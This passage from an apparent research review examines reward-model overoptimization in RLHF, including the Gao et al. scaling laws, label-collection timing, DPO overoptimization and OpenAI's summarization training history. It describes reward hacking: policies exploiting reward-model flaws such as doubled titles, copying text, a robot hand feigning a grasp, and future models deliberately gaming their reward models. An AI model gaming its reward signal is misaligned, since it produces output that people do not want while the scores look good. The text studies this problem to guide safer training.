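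In the paper's main comparison, crowdworkers clearly preferred policies trained with these later rounds to policies trained on the earlier "static" dataset. But the policies differed in more than timing, because the later ones also had about 20% more data, a different setting for reinforcement learning, and a reward model that could process 2,048 tokens of a conversation instead of 1,024.

A controlled experiment removed all three of these differences. The team trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each, then trained one policy against each of them with identical settings. One reward model used only the base data, which came mostly from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources:

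- the base data;
- responses chosen by best-of-n, which means drawing several responses and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest;
- responses from policies that had already trained by reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers compared versions of the two policies from several points in training and clearly preferred the one whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

This is good evidence that a reward model learns more from some comparisons than from others. Comparisons between better responses are also harder to predict. Anthropic's final reward model predicted the human choice 74% of the time on base data, 70% on best-of-n data and 67% on responses from trained policies. Once a policy has stopped making obvious mistakes, its responses are close in quality and fall into this harder group.

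Some doubts remain because the team ran each version only once, and crowdworkers both labeled the training data and judged the results. Each run also took some of its prompts from its own comparisons, so the policies were trained on different prompts.

The two reward models were trained on equal numbers of comparisons, but those totals leave out the earlier labels that went into the models that wrote the improved responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a project working in rounds needs fewer labels overall. Each reward model also stayed fixed while its policy trained, so neither policy received new labels during training. The experiment supports collecting labels in batches, by labeling the outputs of a partly trained policy before training the next one.

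### A tenfold saving, in simulation

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared one-time, batched and continuous label collection in a single setup. They trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, each with one choice between two responses. A simulator made every choice in place of human labelers, using a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It picked each winner at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability, to imitate the inconsistency of human labelers.

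The one-time version took all its responses from the starting model. The batched version trained a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 choices, on all the data collected so far, and the new policy wrote the next batch of responses. The continuous version updated both models after every 64 choices. The batched and continuous versions both performed much better than the one-time version.

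The largest saving came from a variant of continuous collection that also selected which responses to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and a set of 100 small networks predicted which of any two the labeler would prefer. The labeler was then asked to compare the pair on which those predictions varied most. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would give the reward model useful information, whereas a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would give it almost none.

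This variant, with fewer than 20,000 choices, matched one-time collection with 200,000. At $1 per choice, the low end of Lambert's estimate for human labels, the cost would fall from $200,000 to under $20,000.

Only part of that saving comes from timing, since the variant also picked informative pairs. The continuous versions also trained the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, while the one-time version used random pairs. The batched version doesn't help separate these effects at 20,000 choices, because its first update came only after 25,600.

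Frequent labels did not keep training stable either. Earlier continuous methods improved for a while and then collapsed, even with new choices arriving in every batch. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse without changing the labels. They added a small positive number to each training signal, which made the policy slightly more likely to repeat what it had just written.

The paper also projects that a million well-chosen labels would be as effective as a billion collected at the start, a thousandfold reduction. This projection extends two fitted curves to a billion labels, 5,000 times the largest one-time batch in the experiment, so it shouldn't be treated as a measured result.

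The tenfold saving was measured with a simulated labeler that answered at once and never changed its standards. The same simulator judged the finished policies, so a policy could have scored well by learning behavior that the simulator rated highly but people would dislike. With human labelers, collecting 20,000 choices in groups of 64 would require waiting for answers more than 300 times. The paper does not report the number of runs per method, and it states that it was not intended to provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

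### When nobody labels the later rounds

Studies of direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not require a separate reward model, often find that repeated rounds of training beat training on one fixed batch. In the usual iterative version, each round uses new samples, but a reward model trained on the first batch labels them. The improvement is therefore not evidence that new human labels are worth paying for.

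Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, asked why the rounds help in this case, since processing the original labels through a reward model can't add information to them. They attributed much of the gain to having a separate reward model, which plain DPO lacks.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's public dataset. A larger reward model served as the gold reward and supplied the original labels. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt. A fixed reward model trained on the original labels picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair.

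They also tried each half of this procedure alone. A DPO policy has an implied score for every output, based on how much more likely the output has become since training began, and one iterative version used this score in place of the separate reward model. The paper's own method, DP3O, trains a separate reward model but generates no new responses. It softens the original labels, so that a near tie might count as 55% to 45% instead of an outright win.

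| Method | New responses? | Separate reward model? | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed batch | no | no | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO with implied scores | yes | no | 66.8% |
| DP3O | no | yes | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | yes | yes | 72.7% |

The average covers comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the preferred responses in the dataset. The paper reports one number for each method, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

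The separate reward model alone closes about half of the 9.4-point gap between ordinary and iterative DPO, and new responses account for the rest. The paper's description of DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO is generous, because DP3O scores almost five points lower, though it trained in only 1.55 hours instead of 2.67.

The reward model seems to help because it is less able than DPO to memorize mistakes. Both methods start from the same language model, but the reward model adds only a small layer that outputs one number. In a smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters, that layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the output layer used to compute DPO's implied scores has about 103 million. When Zhang and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, DPO learned them almost perfectly and the reward model could not.

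This is encouraging for the cost of human labeling, because a single batch of labels supported three rounds of improvement. A gain from iterating therefore does not by itself show that people must keep labeling. Some of the gain was already available from the first batch, but plain DPO had failed to extract it.

The lack of a separate reward model can't explain the differences found in the earlier experiments, because Ziegler and colleagues and Bai and colleagues used separate reward models on both sides of their comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also did not send the later responses back to the gold reward for new labels, so their experiment doesn't show how much those labels would have added to the 72.7%.

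### What decides whether timing matters

In Pong and summarization, unlike the style tasks, the starting policy rarely did what the task required. An untrained Pong player seldom wins a point. The original GPT-2 model wrote an accurate summary in only 6 of 30 cases on each dataset, so labelers who saw only its summaries must often have been choosing among inaccurate ones. Cheerful sentences, however, are common in ordinary fiction. Early labels probably work well when the first outputs already include good examples of what people want, even if they are a minority.

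On an easy task, a reward model trained once can still work after the policy has moved far from the original model. In the sentiment experiment, the team held the KL divergence at about 10 nats, so a typical continuation from the trained policy was about 22,000 times as likely as under the original model. Labelers must have seen few such texts in the first batch, yet the one-time reward model guided the policy as well as the continuously updated one. A reward model can extrapolate a long way when the quality it has learned, such as cheerfulness, keeps the same meaning in the new texts.

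It is hard to say how much distance contributed to the summarization result. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the strength of the KL penalty in that experiment instead of the divergence, and they had noticed that runs with the same penalty could end up at quite different distances. Labelers may therefore have been comparing policies that had moved by different amounts. None of these experiments varied distance and timing separately on one task, which would settle the question.

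Poor labels can cancel the benefit of further rounds or make them harmful. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment after reversing some of the original labels at random. With 30% reversed, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%, but fell behind DP3O at 59.6%. With 45% reversed, iterative DPO's average win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third, compared with 37.6% for ordinary DPO. The unreliable reward model had confidently labeled every new batch of responses, so the policy was trained on its errors in each round.

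Random errors like these average out with enough labels, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. More labels would not have fixed the copying problem, because the labelers' errors all favored the same kind of summary. A new round of human labeling can correct a shared error only if the developers first notice it and change the instructions or the labelers.

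## Experiments on how far a fixed reward model can be optimized

A project that collects labels only once must choose how long to train against the resulting reward model. One batch of labels is enough if output quality keeps rising throughout training, but if quality peaks early, the project needs new labels or a way to stop near the peak. Several teams have looked for this peak by optimizing increasingly hard against a fixed reward model.

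### The curve that people judged

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 47,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Human labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

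Under light optimization, the summaries improved. With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually less than before. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's score was anti-correlated with human preference.

One policy at the far end of the curve had moved about 250 nats from the starting model, while the two policies in the paper's main results, which the team trained against later reward models, had moved 14 and 18 nats. The curve therefore shows that a fixed reward model fails eventually, but not that it fails as soon as the policy starts to change. The failure can't be seen in the reward model's own score.

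When the team gave its final reward models pairs of summaries in which one was deliberately poor, the models made errors that a policy could exploit. The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end for 66% of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where writers don't ask for advice. The 6.7-billion-parameter model made that mistake only about 25% of the time, but it preferred a post's title written twice to the title alone in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. Such errors do little harm while few summaries contain a doubled title or a stray question, but training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so it can make these flaws common too.

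A learned reward model could still be optimized further than a fixed formula before quality stopped improving. In best-of-n tests with up to 2,048 summaries, selecting by ROUGE, which measures word overlap, reached peak quality sooner than selecting by any of the reward models, and that peak was much lower.

### Splitting the labels in half

Judging a range of policies takes many human comparisons, so Bai and colleagues looked for a warning sign of overfitting that required less labeling. They split their existing comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and used the other only to score the results, to check whether the policies had overfit to the first.

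At first the two scores rose together. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the reward model used in training gave the higher score. Part of the apparent improvement after that point came from errors specific to one half of the data. The team found the same pattern with all seven model sizes they tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

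The two scores can separate before or after true quality peaks. The second score can keep rising after the separation, only more slowly, so people might still prefer the later policies. The separation can also come too late. Bai and colleagues warn that the two reward models may share the same weaknesses, since both learned from similar conversations judged by similar people. In the straight-line example from the theory section, lines fitted to two halves of the old comparisons would both slope upward at about 0.6 points per word, so they would still agree at 80 words, well after true quality had begun to fall.

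### A standard that answers for free

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure the whole curve precisely, which would have taken far more human judgments than they could pay for. They replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a fixed model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, preferring the one it scored higher in each pair, and the team set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. These are called proxies because they stand in for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model stands in for people.

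The team then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning in some experiments and best-of-n in others, and measured the gold score along the way. One prompt in the paper was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that the 12-million-parameter proxy, the smallest in that example, scored highest in larger and larger sets.

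| Responses to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward model scored a correct answer highest among ten responses to one prompt, but among a hundred responses it gave a much higher score to a wrong answer. Results for single prompts vary erratically, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

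### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by

d = √(KL divergence from the starting model)

Plotting reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, makes the curves simpler. Near the starting point, KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy, while reward grows in proportion to the change. Bai and colleagues had already noticed that a reward model's score rises almost linearly with d for much of training. For best-of-n, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives the divergence, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Choosing from 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.

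With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the gold score for best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. In both laws, α describes how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance before the reward model's errors build up, and β describes how quickly those errors eat into the gain. The constants differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The peak for reinforcement learning is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance.

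The team chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and the law then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning law had no such test, because the team had seen the full range of data before choosing its form. That law also can't be right for very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as two kinds of error. If the proxy's score were true quality plus random noise, both following bell curves, some outputs would score high only because of the noise. If the noise varied as much as quality did, only half of any increase in score would reflect better quality. Quality would still keep rising with the score, so this kind of noise can't make it fall. The team thinks the fall, and most of β, comes from outputs unlike those in the training data. They too give answer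 length as an example.

At the same KL divergence, best-of-n improved and overoptimized much more than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can increase KL divergence through changes unrelated to the reward, so a safe distance measured for one method doesn't show what distance is safe for the other. The two methods look more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score. Similarly, people in the study by Stiennon and colleagues judged the two methods about equally good at equal reward-model scores.

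### What size and labels change

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore seems to help mainly by making fewer of the errors that build up with distance.

More labels also raised the peak and reduced the later loss, though the constants changed less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repetition couldn't make up for the missing labels. A reward model that made four passes over 2,000 comparisons ended with a test loss of 0.684, hardly better than the 0.686 it reached after one pass. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought the loss down to 0.655. (Pure guessing gives 0.693.)

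A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The team had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. However, they tried only two sizes, both much smaller than current frontier models.

### Renewing the reward model k times

The reinforcement-learning law allows a rough calculation of what later rounds of labels are worth. Suppose a project covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Before each round it collects comparisons of the current policy's outputs and trains a new reward model. Each round then covers a distance of d/k, and by the law it adds

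(d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)]

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, all k rounds together add

k · (d/k) · [α − β log d + β log k] = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Training in k rounds gains βd log k more than a single round over the same distance d. Gao and colleagues give the same result in their remarks on iterated training. New rounds help with the errors that build up as the policy moves away from the labeled outputs, because each new reward model starts close to the outputs it has to score. They don't help with errors that act like random noise, since the α term is unchanged.

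In an invented example, α = 1, β = 0.3 and the total distance is 10, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 100 nats.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.09 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.59 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.81 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 9.3 |

With one round, the policy's gain is already close to its peak, which comes at a distance of 10.3 from the starting policy. Training longer against the same reward model would add almost nothing, and by a distance of 28 the whole gain would be gone. Four rounds more than double the gain without moving the policy any farther from its start.

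Every doubling of the number of rounds adds 2.1 points, but it also doubles the labeling if each round needs a full batch. If a project instead divided a fixed number of labels among the rounds, each reward model would learn from fewer comparisons and have a higher β. With α unchanged, four rounds would still beat one as long as β stayed below about 0.75, two and a half times its original value. But α would probably get worse too, which would make the margin smaller.

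The calculation depends on two assumptions that Gao and colleagues state. The first is that distances add up, so four rounds of 2.5 take the policy to 10. They observed that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows steadily, which supports this assumption. The second, that α and β stay the same in every round, is harder to believe. Bai and colleagues found choices between trained policies' responses harder to predict, so a later batch of the same size may produce a worse reward model.

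Adding rounds must also stop helping at some point. The formula gives unlimited gains as k increases because it depends more and more on the law's behavior at tiny distances, where the law is wrong. Gao and colleagues expected the law to break down below some minimum distance but did not know what that distance was. They left experiments with several rounds to later work, so βd log k is a prediction from single-round data. The formula requires the labels in later rounds to follow the true standard but doesn't specify who provides them. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the gold model would provide them.

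### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods that train no separate reward model avoid overoptimization. They studied DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, which train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. They used Reddit summaries, models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and seven settings for how far each policy could move from its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often a policy's summary beat the one in the dataset.

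All three methods produced the same rise and fall in performance. When the policy was allowed to move far from its starting point, it often did best after training on only a quarter of the comparisons, then got worse as it trained on the rest. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest did better, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d, the same form as their best-of-n law, fitted them about equally well.

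The cause can't be quite the same as before, because these methods never ask a reward model to score new outputs. Rafailov and colleagues blame the large number of policies that fit the comparisons equally well. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. DPO's loss is at its minimum when the policy divides its probability equally between the first two, but also when it always gives the third. The labels determine only how the judged responses compare with each other, so training can shift probability to a response nobody has judged.

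The decline was hard to predict from ordinary training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a policy's implied scores predicted preferences and how good its summaries were. Correcting for length, a known weakness of DPO, changed which policies did best at each distance, but their quality still peaked and then fell.

### How much a larger first batch buys

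If one batch of comparisons stops being useful too soon, a project could collect a bigger one at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the best achievable quality grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of M.

The argument begins with a simplified world. The quality of every possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the most a policy can do with them is pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Separately, a policy that moves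 by at most K nats can gain no more than σ√(2K). Both limits apply, so

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If every response is relevant (p = 1), increasing the number of labels, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit they set on quality from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, a 37% gain from 500 times as many labels. The formula also suggests that the distance the policy moves in training, K, should grow in line with log(pM). If the policy moves less than this, some of the labels' value goes unused, and if it moves more, it goes beyond what the labels can support.

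To test this, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while M itself accounted for only 57.1%.

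The flattening is clear, but its exact shape is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference was far from statistically significant. The square root had a clearer advantage with the two larger proxies. Adding realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, loosened the fits slightly, to around 95% to 96%.

The experiment also varied the number of prompts and training updates along with the number of labels. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the reward model received one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Some of the early improvement must have come from training on more kinds of prompt and for longer, and the results can't separate these effects from the value of additional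 judgments.

The theory assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance, without knowing the quality of the responses. That describes one-time collection, and the slow growth is a reason to doubt that enlarging the first batch will be enough. But Aouad and colleagues left for future work the case where comparisons are chosen in response to earlier results, so they don't show that the same number of later labels would do better. They also didn't train any policies, but selected or reweighted responses from one unchanged model. This can't show what happens when a policy learns to write things that model would almost never write.

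### Penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty requires no labels, but Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without one had the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping early. It also raised the proxy's score at a given distance without raising the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

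In Bai and colleagues' training, the penalty had almost no effect. They multiplied the divergence by 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference corresponds to a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

A different kind of penalty may do more. When Ackermann and colleagues moved the penalty's reference point at each stage, the win rate rose even with the original reward model, though they tried this in only one run. So a project may be able to get more out of its first labels by optimizing the policy better, but that doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

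To stop early, developers have to know where the peak is. In all of these experiments, the researchers found it using the true standard or a substitute for it. Stiennon and colleagues used labelers' judgments, Gao and colleagues used the gold score, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments. Even the curve that Aouad and colleagues report for growing batches assumes perfect stopping, because for each reward model they picked the number of responses that gave the highest gold score. A project with no fresh judgments would have only the reward model's score, which keeps rising past the peak.

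A few hundred human comparisons of policies from different points in training might be enough to choose a stopping point, and collecting them costs far less than a new training batch. This is probably the strongest case for saying that early stopping replaces new labels, since most later labeling becomes occasional checking. But the project is then limited to the best result it can get from the first reward model. In the invented example, a project that stops at exactly the right point gets 3.1 points, compared with 7.3 for one that uses four reward models.

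Fixed stopping rules are less dependable. The rule that K should grow with log(pM) needs no new judgments, but nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, and the team tested the rule by selecting responses instead of training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits best-of-n could stop reinforcement learning far too soon.

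### Ensembles and larger reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same job, often on the same labels with different random starting points. When the members score an output differently, at least one must be wrong, so developers can subtract points for the difference or use the lowest score. Either method lowers the reward for outputs that only one member scores highly, so the policy is less likely to learn to produce them.

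Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The length example shows why this is plausible. If each member of the ensemble can fit a curve, chance differences in the data will lead some members to place the best length at 50 words and others at 80, and their disagreement will hold the policy back. If each member can fit only a straight line, all of them will score longer texts higher, so there will be no such disagreement to restrain the policy.

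Even when an ensemble works as intended, the policy stays near the old data because the scores elsewhere are uncertain. Someone still has to label outputs outside that data before the policy can safely produce them. An ensemble can help choose which outputs to label, as it did for Asghari and colleagues, and so reduce the number of new labels a project needs.

Larger reward models are the most promising remedy because they make fewer errors in the first place. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the number of labels. Larger reward models also did better in Bai and colleagues' split-data test and Gao and colleagues' measurements.

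Under the reinforcement-learning law, a modest reduction in β can move the peak a long way. In the invented example, if α stays at 1 and β drops from 0.3 for the smaller reward model to 0.2 for the larger one, the peak moves from a distance of 10 to 55, and its height rises from 3.1 to 10.9. At a distance of 10, where the smaller model peaks, the larger one yields 5.4 and is still improving. Four rounds with the smaller model would yield 7.3, but a project that needed only 5.4 could skip them.

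A large enough reward model could let a project finish optimizing before it needs new labels. These experiments can't settle whether any real reward model does this for a demanding task. All of Gao and colleagues' proxies were smaller than the gold model they imitated, and size didn't remove every error in Stiennon and colleagues' tests, where the larger reward model was more easily misled by a doubled title. Extra size also can't supply information that the labels lack. If the first outputs contain no good examples of what people want, a larger network still has to extrapolate, although it may do so more accurately than a smaller one.

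### What a gold reward leaves out about people

Except for Stiennon and colleagues' curve, the declines in this section were measured by using models to score other models' outputs. A gold reward's scoring criteria never change, and the same is true of Asghari and colleagues' simulated labeler.

The gold model can also be wrong by human standards. In the riddle example, it gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48. Nearly anyone who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge, but the experiment counted it as an improvement when the proxy chose the pothole.

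Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiments is that they measure the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people actually want. They mention a simulated robot hand that human feedback had trained to look as though it was grasping a ball. The labelers' choices were sincere, and a reward model could have predicted them perfectly. New labels from the same people looking from the same angle would have repeated the mistake, so the formula for k rounds does not account for errors of this kind.

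Gao and colleagues' experiments may also make the proxies look better than they are, because the gold model, the proxies and the policies all belonged to the GPT-3 family. The team warns that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. A proxy that shares the gold model's biases could keep agreeing with it about unfamiliar outputs where a person would disagree with both. In that case, human quality would peak earlier than the gold curves suggest.

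Adding random noise to simulated labels doesn't reproduce all the errors people make. Aouad and colleagues flipped labels at random, but people also make systematic errors, as when Ziegler and colleagues' labelers rewarded copying.

The simulations also did not include a policy that could work out how its reward model behaves and deliberately exploit it. Gao and colleagues thought their models, which were in the GPT-3 family, were too weak to do this, and warned that their laws might break down once models could. The distances they measured are therefore a poor basis for deciding how long a much more capable policy can safely train against an old reward model.

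## Training records: OpenAI's summarization models and InstructGPT

Developers who trained models for practical tasks had to decide whether one batch of human labels was enough, and some published detailed accounts. These accounts show what the developers chose but not what would have happened otherwise, because a team that collects four rounds of labels rarely trains a second model on the first round alone for comparison. Teams also have reasons to keep labeling that are unrelated to distribution shift, since a larger dataset usually helps wherever the labels come from.

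Repeated labeling is therefore weak evidence that one batch of labels would not have been enough. The evidence is stronger when the developers collected the new labels on outputs from their latest policies, because they could have bought more labels on the old outputs just as easily.

### From continuous labeling to batches

Ziegler and colleagues got their best summaries by collecting labels continuously, but they recommended against this method. Labeling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning ran together as one system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. They also found it hard to improve one part without changing the others. When a run went wrong, they often switched briefly to a fixed set of labels and trained only the reward model until they found the fault, then switched back until the next one appeared.

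Scale AI, the labeling company, assessed its workers while the models were training, so by the time it identified a poor worker, some of that worker's answers might already have gone into the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished. Deleting the bad labels then could not repair the policy, which had already trained on the reward model's scores.

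Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches as a compromise. They would keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains, then retrain it on all the labels so far before the next round. Labelers can take much longer over each batch, which leaves time to check their work before training on it. The paper cites a 2016 dialogue study by Li, Miller and colleagues that reached similar conclusions after finding in simulation that continuous and batched training performed about equally well.

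The paper described continuous collection as necessary for its best summarization results, and none of these objections was that new labels were unnecessary. OpenAI's move to batches shows that labeling during training was hard to manage, but it gives little evidence of whether a single batch would be enough.

Stiennon and colleagues, an OpenAI team with several of the same members, worked in batches and put much effort into training the labelers. During a paid training period, new labelers saw which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading the original post and comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the lowest performers. In a check on summaries from one of the supervised models, labelers agreed with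 researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Reward models became less accurate when the team discarded labels that workers had given with low confidence, and discarding labels from the workers who agreed least with the others did not help. Since neither kind of filtering helped, if batching improved the data, it probably did so by giving researchers time to teach the labelers.

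The resulting policies did not come to rely on copying, as the earlier project's policies had. The larger policy's summaries had a 46.0% overlap with the original posts, measured by shared word pairs, slightly less than the 48.9% for the supervised model it started from. Better labeling may be only part of the reason. The starting model had already been trained on human-written summaries, and a policy that Ziegler and colleagues started in a similar way copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts.

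### Four generations of reward model

Stiennon and colleagues' appendix lists how many labels each of their reward models was trained on and where the two summaries in each comparison came from. The history below adds up those entries. An "optimized" summary is one that a reinforcement-learning policy wrote or a reward model picked through best-of-n sampling.

| Generation | New labels | Running total | New labels with an optimized summary | New labels with a reinforcement-learning policy's summary |
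|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 31,124 | 41,914 | 4,192 (13%) | 0 |
| 3 | 5,231 | 47,145 | 4,793 (92%) | 2,599 (50%) |
| 4 | 17,564 | 64,709 | 15,074 (86%) | 12,081 (69%) |

Nearly two-thirds of the labels went to the first two generations, and most of those compared supervised models' summaries with each other or with human-written ones. From the third generation on, the team mainly labeled outputs that an earlier reward model had helped produce. The team trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, so the fourth still learned from the first 10,790.

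The labeled summaries also moved farther from the starting model with each generation. In the second generation, the only optimized summaries were best-of-8 picks, which have a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the starting model. The third generation added best-of-63 picks, at 3.2 nats, and summaries from a first reinforcement-learning policy, at 1.8 nats. The fourth added summaries from policies trained against the third-generation reward model, at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats.

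The team's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy then moved 18.0 nats during training. Its reward model had therefore already been trained on people's judgments of a policy that had moved about as far under the same KL penalty. The third-generation reward model, by contrast, was used to train policies to 19 nats, and to 250 for the overoptimization curve, although its training data included no labels on a reinforcement-learning policy beyond 1.8 nats.

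Nearly half the labels in the last round (8,665) compared two summaries from the same reinforcement-learning policy. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on these pairs, which were the hardest to judge, compared with about 80% when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a human writer. The labels most similar to the reward model's next task were therefore among the least reliable in the dataset.

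The researchers used four rounds without establishing that the task needed them. "We didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from," they wrote. They chose what seemed best at the time and thought a simpler, more systematic approach would probably give the same results.

It is clearer that reward models reduced the number of human labels needed per training episode. Each reinforcement-learning run needed scores for a million summaries, but the whole project, which included several runs, used fewer than 65,000 human comparisons. Collecting those comparisons still took thousands of hours, and the team could not afford an equally expensive set of human-written summaries to test whether the money would have been better spent on those.

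### Whether the last round helped

Stiennon and colleagues included both the third- and fourth-generation reward models in their best-of-n test, and every reward model in it beat ROUGE. They do not claim that the fourth generation did better than the third.

Even a clear win for the fourth generation would have been hard to interpret, because it had 37% more labels and successive reward models also benefited from better training settings and cleaner data. The test used summaries from a supervised model, while most of the new labels were for summaries from reinforcement-learning policies, so any advantage from those labels might not have appeared.

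The team found that doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, the last round, which added 37% more labels, would raise accuracy by about half a point. This estimate assumes that all labels are equally useful, but in theory, labels on the current policy's outputs should be more useful than average when the policy is about to train further.

The project did produce the two policies needed for a better test. Both started from the same supervised model and used the same KL penalty, but one was trained against the third-generation reward model and the other against the fourth. The paper doesn't report a direct human comparison of their summaries, which would have shown how much the last round helped, apart from the changes in training settings and data cleaning.

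It does report how well the final reward model judged the policy that had trained against it. The figures come from the 6.7-billion-parameter models, and in each comparison both summaries came from the same model:

| Source of both summaries | Reward model agrees with a labeler | Two labelers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Final policy | 62.3% | 60.4% |

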